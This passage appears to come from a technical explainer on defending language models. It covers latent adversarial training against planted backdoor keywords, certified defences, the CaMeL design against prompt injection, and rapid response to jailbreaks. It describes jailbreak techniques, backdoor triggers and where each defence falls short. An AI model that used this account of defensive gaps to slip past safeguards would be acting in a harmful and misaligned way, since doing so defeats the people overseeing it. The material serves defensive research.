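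The judge cannot run the model on an input that nobody has, so it must predict how the model would behave from its internal workings. A model could contain its trigger in a scrambled form that is very hard to recognise. In Hubinger's proposal, the judge is a more capable system built from the model itself, with human help, so a model that had already gone wrong might make a poor judge. He suggests using an earlier, trusted version to look for when a problem first appeared. The proposal replaces the search for attacks with the unsolved problem of understanding a network well enough to predict its behaviour, and it remains more a research plan than a working method.

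### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training is a simpler idea that researchers can already run. The attacker changes the numbers inside the network and leaves the input alone. Let $f$ be the network's earlier layers, which turn an input $x$ into activations, and let $g$ be the later layers, which turn the activations into an output. Casper and colleagues train the model to solve:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

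This is the min-max objective from image training, except that the attacker adds the change $\delta_i$ to the activations instead of the pixels. The program again uses projected gradient descent to search for the change. Casper and colleagues use these attacks because a change inside the network might trigger a failure even when nobody knows which input would cause it. They do not expect a real opponent to be able to change the activations.

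Suppose a network stores a value that is 1 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise, and that its later layers misbehave when the value exceeds 0.5. An attacker that changes this layer only has to raise one number by slightly more than 0.5. But if the value runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 50, an attacker limited to a total change of 6 will fail. An attacker working on an earlier layer, before the network multiplies the factors, would still have to supply the factors in some form. Latent training therefore depends on choosing a suitable layer and limit. A very large limit lets the attacker create activations that no real input would produce, and training against those can make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

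In their image experiment, Casper and colleagues planted eight triggers in an ImageNet classifier and tested it on 18 kinds of attack absent from its training. They measured the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Latent training improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the unfamiliar attacks and for triggers that were small image patches. For triggers made of natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. On a text classification task, it was about 1%.

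In text generation, latent training removed planted triggers better than adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another, although the triggers were the same. Casper and colleagues also found latent training less predictable and harder to configure, and could not give a principled way to choose the size of the changes.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the attacker search specifically for changes that make the model produce a harmful reply, then trained the model to give a harmless one despite them. They applied this to five language models in which other researchers had planted keywords that unlocked harmful answers. The training used ordinary prompts and a separate collection of harmful text, but not the keywords.

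The table gives safety scores for three of the models, where higher is better. Preference training teaches a model to favour harmless replies over harmful ones.

| Keyword | Original model, keyword present | Preference training, keyword present | With latent attacks, keyword present | With latent attacks, keyword absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
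| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Latent attacks made a large difference even though the training program was not given the keywords. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem posed in *Sleeper Agents*, but that goes further than their evidence. The keyword still lowered the score in all three models, by almost four points in the second. They also did not test the original sleeper-agent models. The method requires the developer to know roughly what bad behaviour to look for, so someone who knew only that a backdoor existed would have no target to give the attacker.

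The method also helped against jailbreaks. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that supply the first words of the model's reply succeeded 48.8% of the time before any added training, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after training that also attacked the embeddings and activations. On an older Llama model, this combined training roughly matched or beat R2D2 on nearly every measure, using less than 1/700 of the computation. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand, including one disguised as a school history question about how people used to make petrol bombs.

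Another of their experiments suggests that the training hides some abilities without removing them. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. Models without latent training recovered 74.7% of the lost performance on average, compared with 59.9% for models with it.

Researchers still use latent training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how it changes a model's internal representation of refusal. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reimplements it alongside a newer defence, running 500 training steps with attacks on the embeddings and three deeper layers. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) describes such methods as fundamentally limited because the attacks used in training produce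 too narrow a range of harmful behaviour. It proposes an attacker without a fixed target and reports that this attacker covers more kinds of behaviour.

A latent attacker does not have to find a jailbreak's wording, but it can still miss kinds of failure. Hu and colleagues' model trained on perturbed embeddings, the first activations in the network, also complied with most requests when given diffusion-written prompts.

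### Bounds over a declared set

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack in a stated set can succeed. The proof sets an upper bound on attack success within that set, which testing against a trained attacker cannot do.

Randomised smoothing is the certification method that researchers have applied most successfully to large image classifiers. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives the leading answer on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the final answer cannot change if the attacker's change has an $L_2$ size below:

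$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula comes from the worst case among all classifiers with the same $p$, in which a flat boundary separates the leading answer from the others and the attacker pushes the image straight towards it. A push of size $r$ then lowers the leading answer's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$.

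Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, the certified radius is about 1.16. A typical ImageNet picture has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly over these values would move each one by 0.003, which is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. An attacker could also use a change of that size to move a single value across its full range.

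The program has to estimate $p$ by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to classify.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified under any change of $L_2$ size up to 0.5. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification. The method therefore works with large modern networks, but the certified changes are still small and exclude rotations.

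The proof makes no assumption about how the underlying classifier works, so it holds even if a malicious trainer designed that classifier. Smoothing builds a new classifier by averaging over the answers of the one the bank received, and the average cannot change sharply between nearby inputs. The guarantee covers only the new classifier, so it does not conflict with Goldwasser and colleagues' results, which imply that for some training methods no efficient test can distinguish a robust classifier from one with a backdoor at every input. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a version of this defence, and warn that a trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change to the input.

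For text, the set of attacks covered has to be defined differently. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues introduced a defence that removes words or word fragments one at a time from the end of a prompt, then runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If an attacker adds at most 20 fragments to the end of a harmful request, one of the 21 texts checked is the original request. The attack therefore succeeds only if the filter would also have missed the original request. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method certified the detection of more than 90% of harmful requests. The guarantee covers only added endings, so it does not apply when an attacker rewrites the whole request as a scene from a novel, and there is no accepted formal description of all the ways to word the same request.

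### Restricting what untrusted text can cause

A developer can build the system around a model so that following injected instructions does little damage, instead of making the model resist them. In 2025 Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described CaMeL, which applies ordinary software security to an AI agent.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. A second model, which cannot use tools, extracts the two details from the notes. A separate interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a security policy before each action.

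An injection hidden in the notes can fool the second model, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the first model never reads the notes. It could replace Bob's address with the attacker's, but a policy can block the agent from sending a private document to an address that came from an untrusted source, or require the user to confirm. This design uses software to enforce the earlier rule that the user's request should determine which actions the agent may take, without relying on a neural network to learn it.

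On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. (The first version of the paper reported 67%.) It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Some of the lost tasks require the agent to read untrusted text before it can choose its actions, such as carrying out the items on an emailed list.

The guarantee holds for every wording of an injection if the interpreter has no bugs and the policies are correct. Somebody has to write those policies, and users who are often asked for confirmation may approve requests without reading them. CaMeL does not stop an injection from changing the content of an answer, for example by making a summary false. It does not protect against jailbreaks, because it treats the user as trusted. It also does not protect against a backdoor in the first model that the user's own request happens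 to trigger.

### Learning from the first successes

Rapid response accepts that some new attacks will work and tries to block each kind soon after it appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this against jailbreaks in 2024. When the developer observes a successful attack, a language model writes many variations of it. In their most effective method, the developer then uses these variations to retrain a filter that screens incoming messages. After the filter was trained using one observed example of each attack strategy, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for other attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for a set of attacks that differed from those observed.

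Real opponents find the attacks here, so the developer's own attacker model does not have to find them first. The method works only if the developer notices the successful attack, later attacks resemble it, and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. If opponents find 50 new strategies a year and each works 20 times before the developer blocks it, 1,000 attacks will succeed each year. That may be acceptable if the result is an offensive reply, but not if a single success could help someone build a weapon or lead an agent to do irreversible damage.

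Learning from examples would also work badly against a signature-based backdoor. The developer might record a triggered input, but because the backdoor is non-replicable, no language model could write working variations of it. The developer would have to find and disable the signature check or stop using the model. The attack could also be hard to notice, since the owner of the secret key can use a different input every time and has no reason to make the results look unusual.
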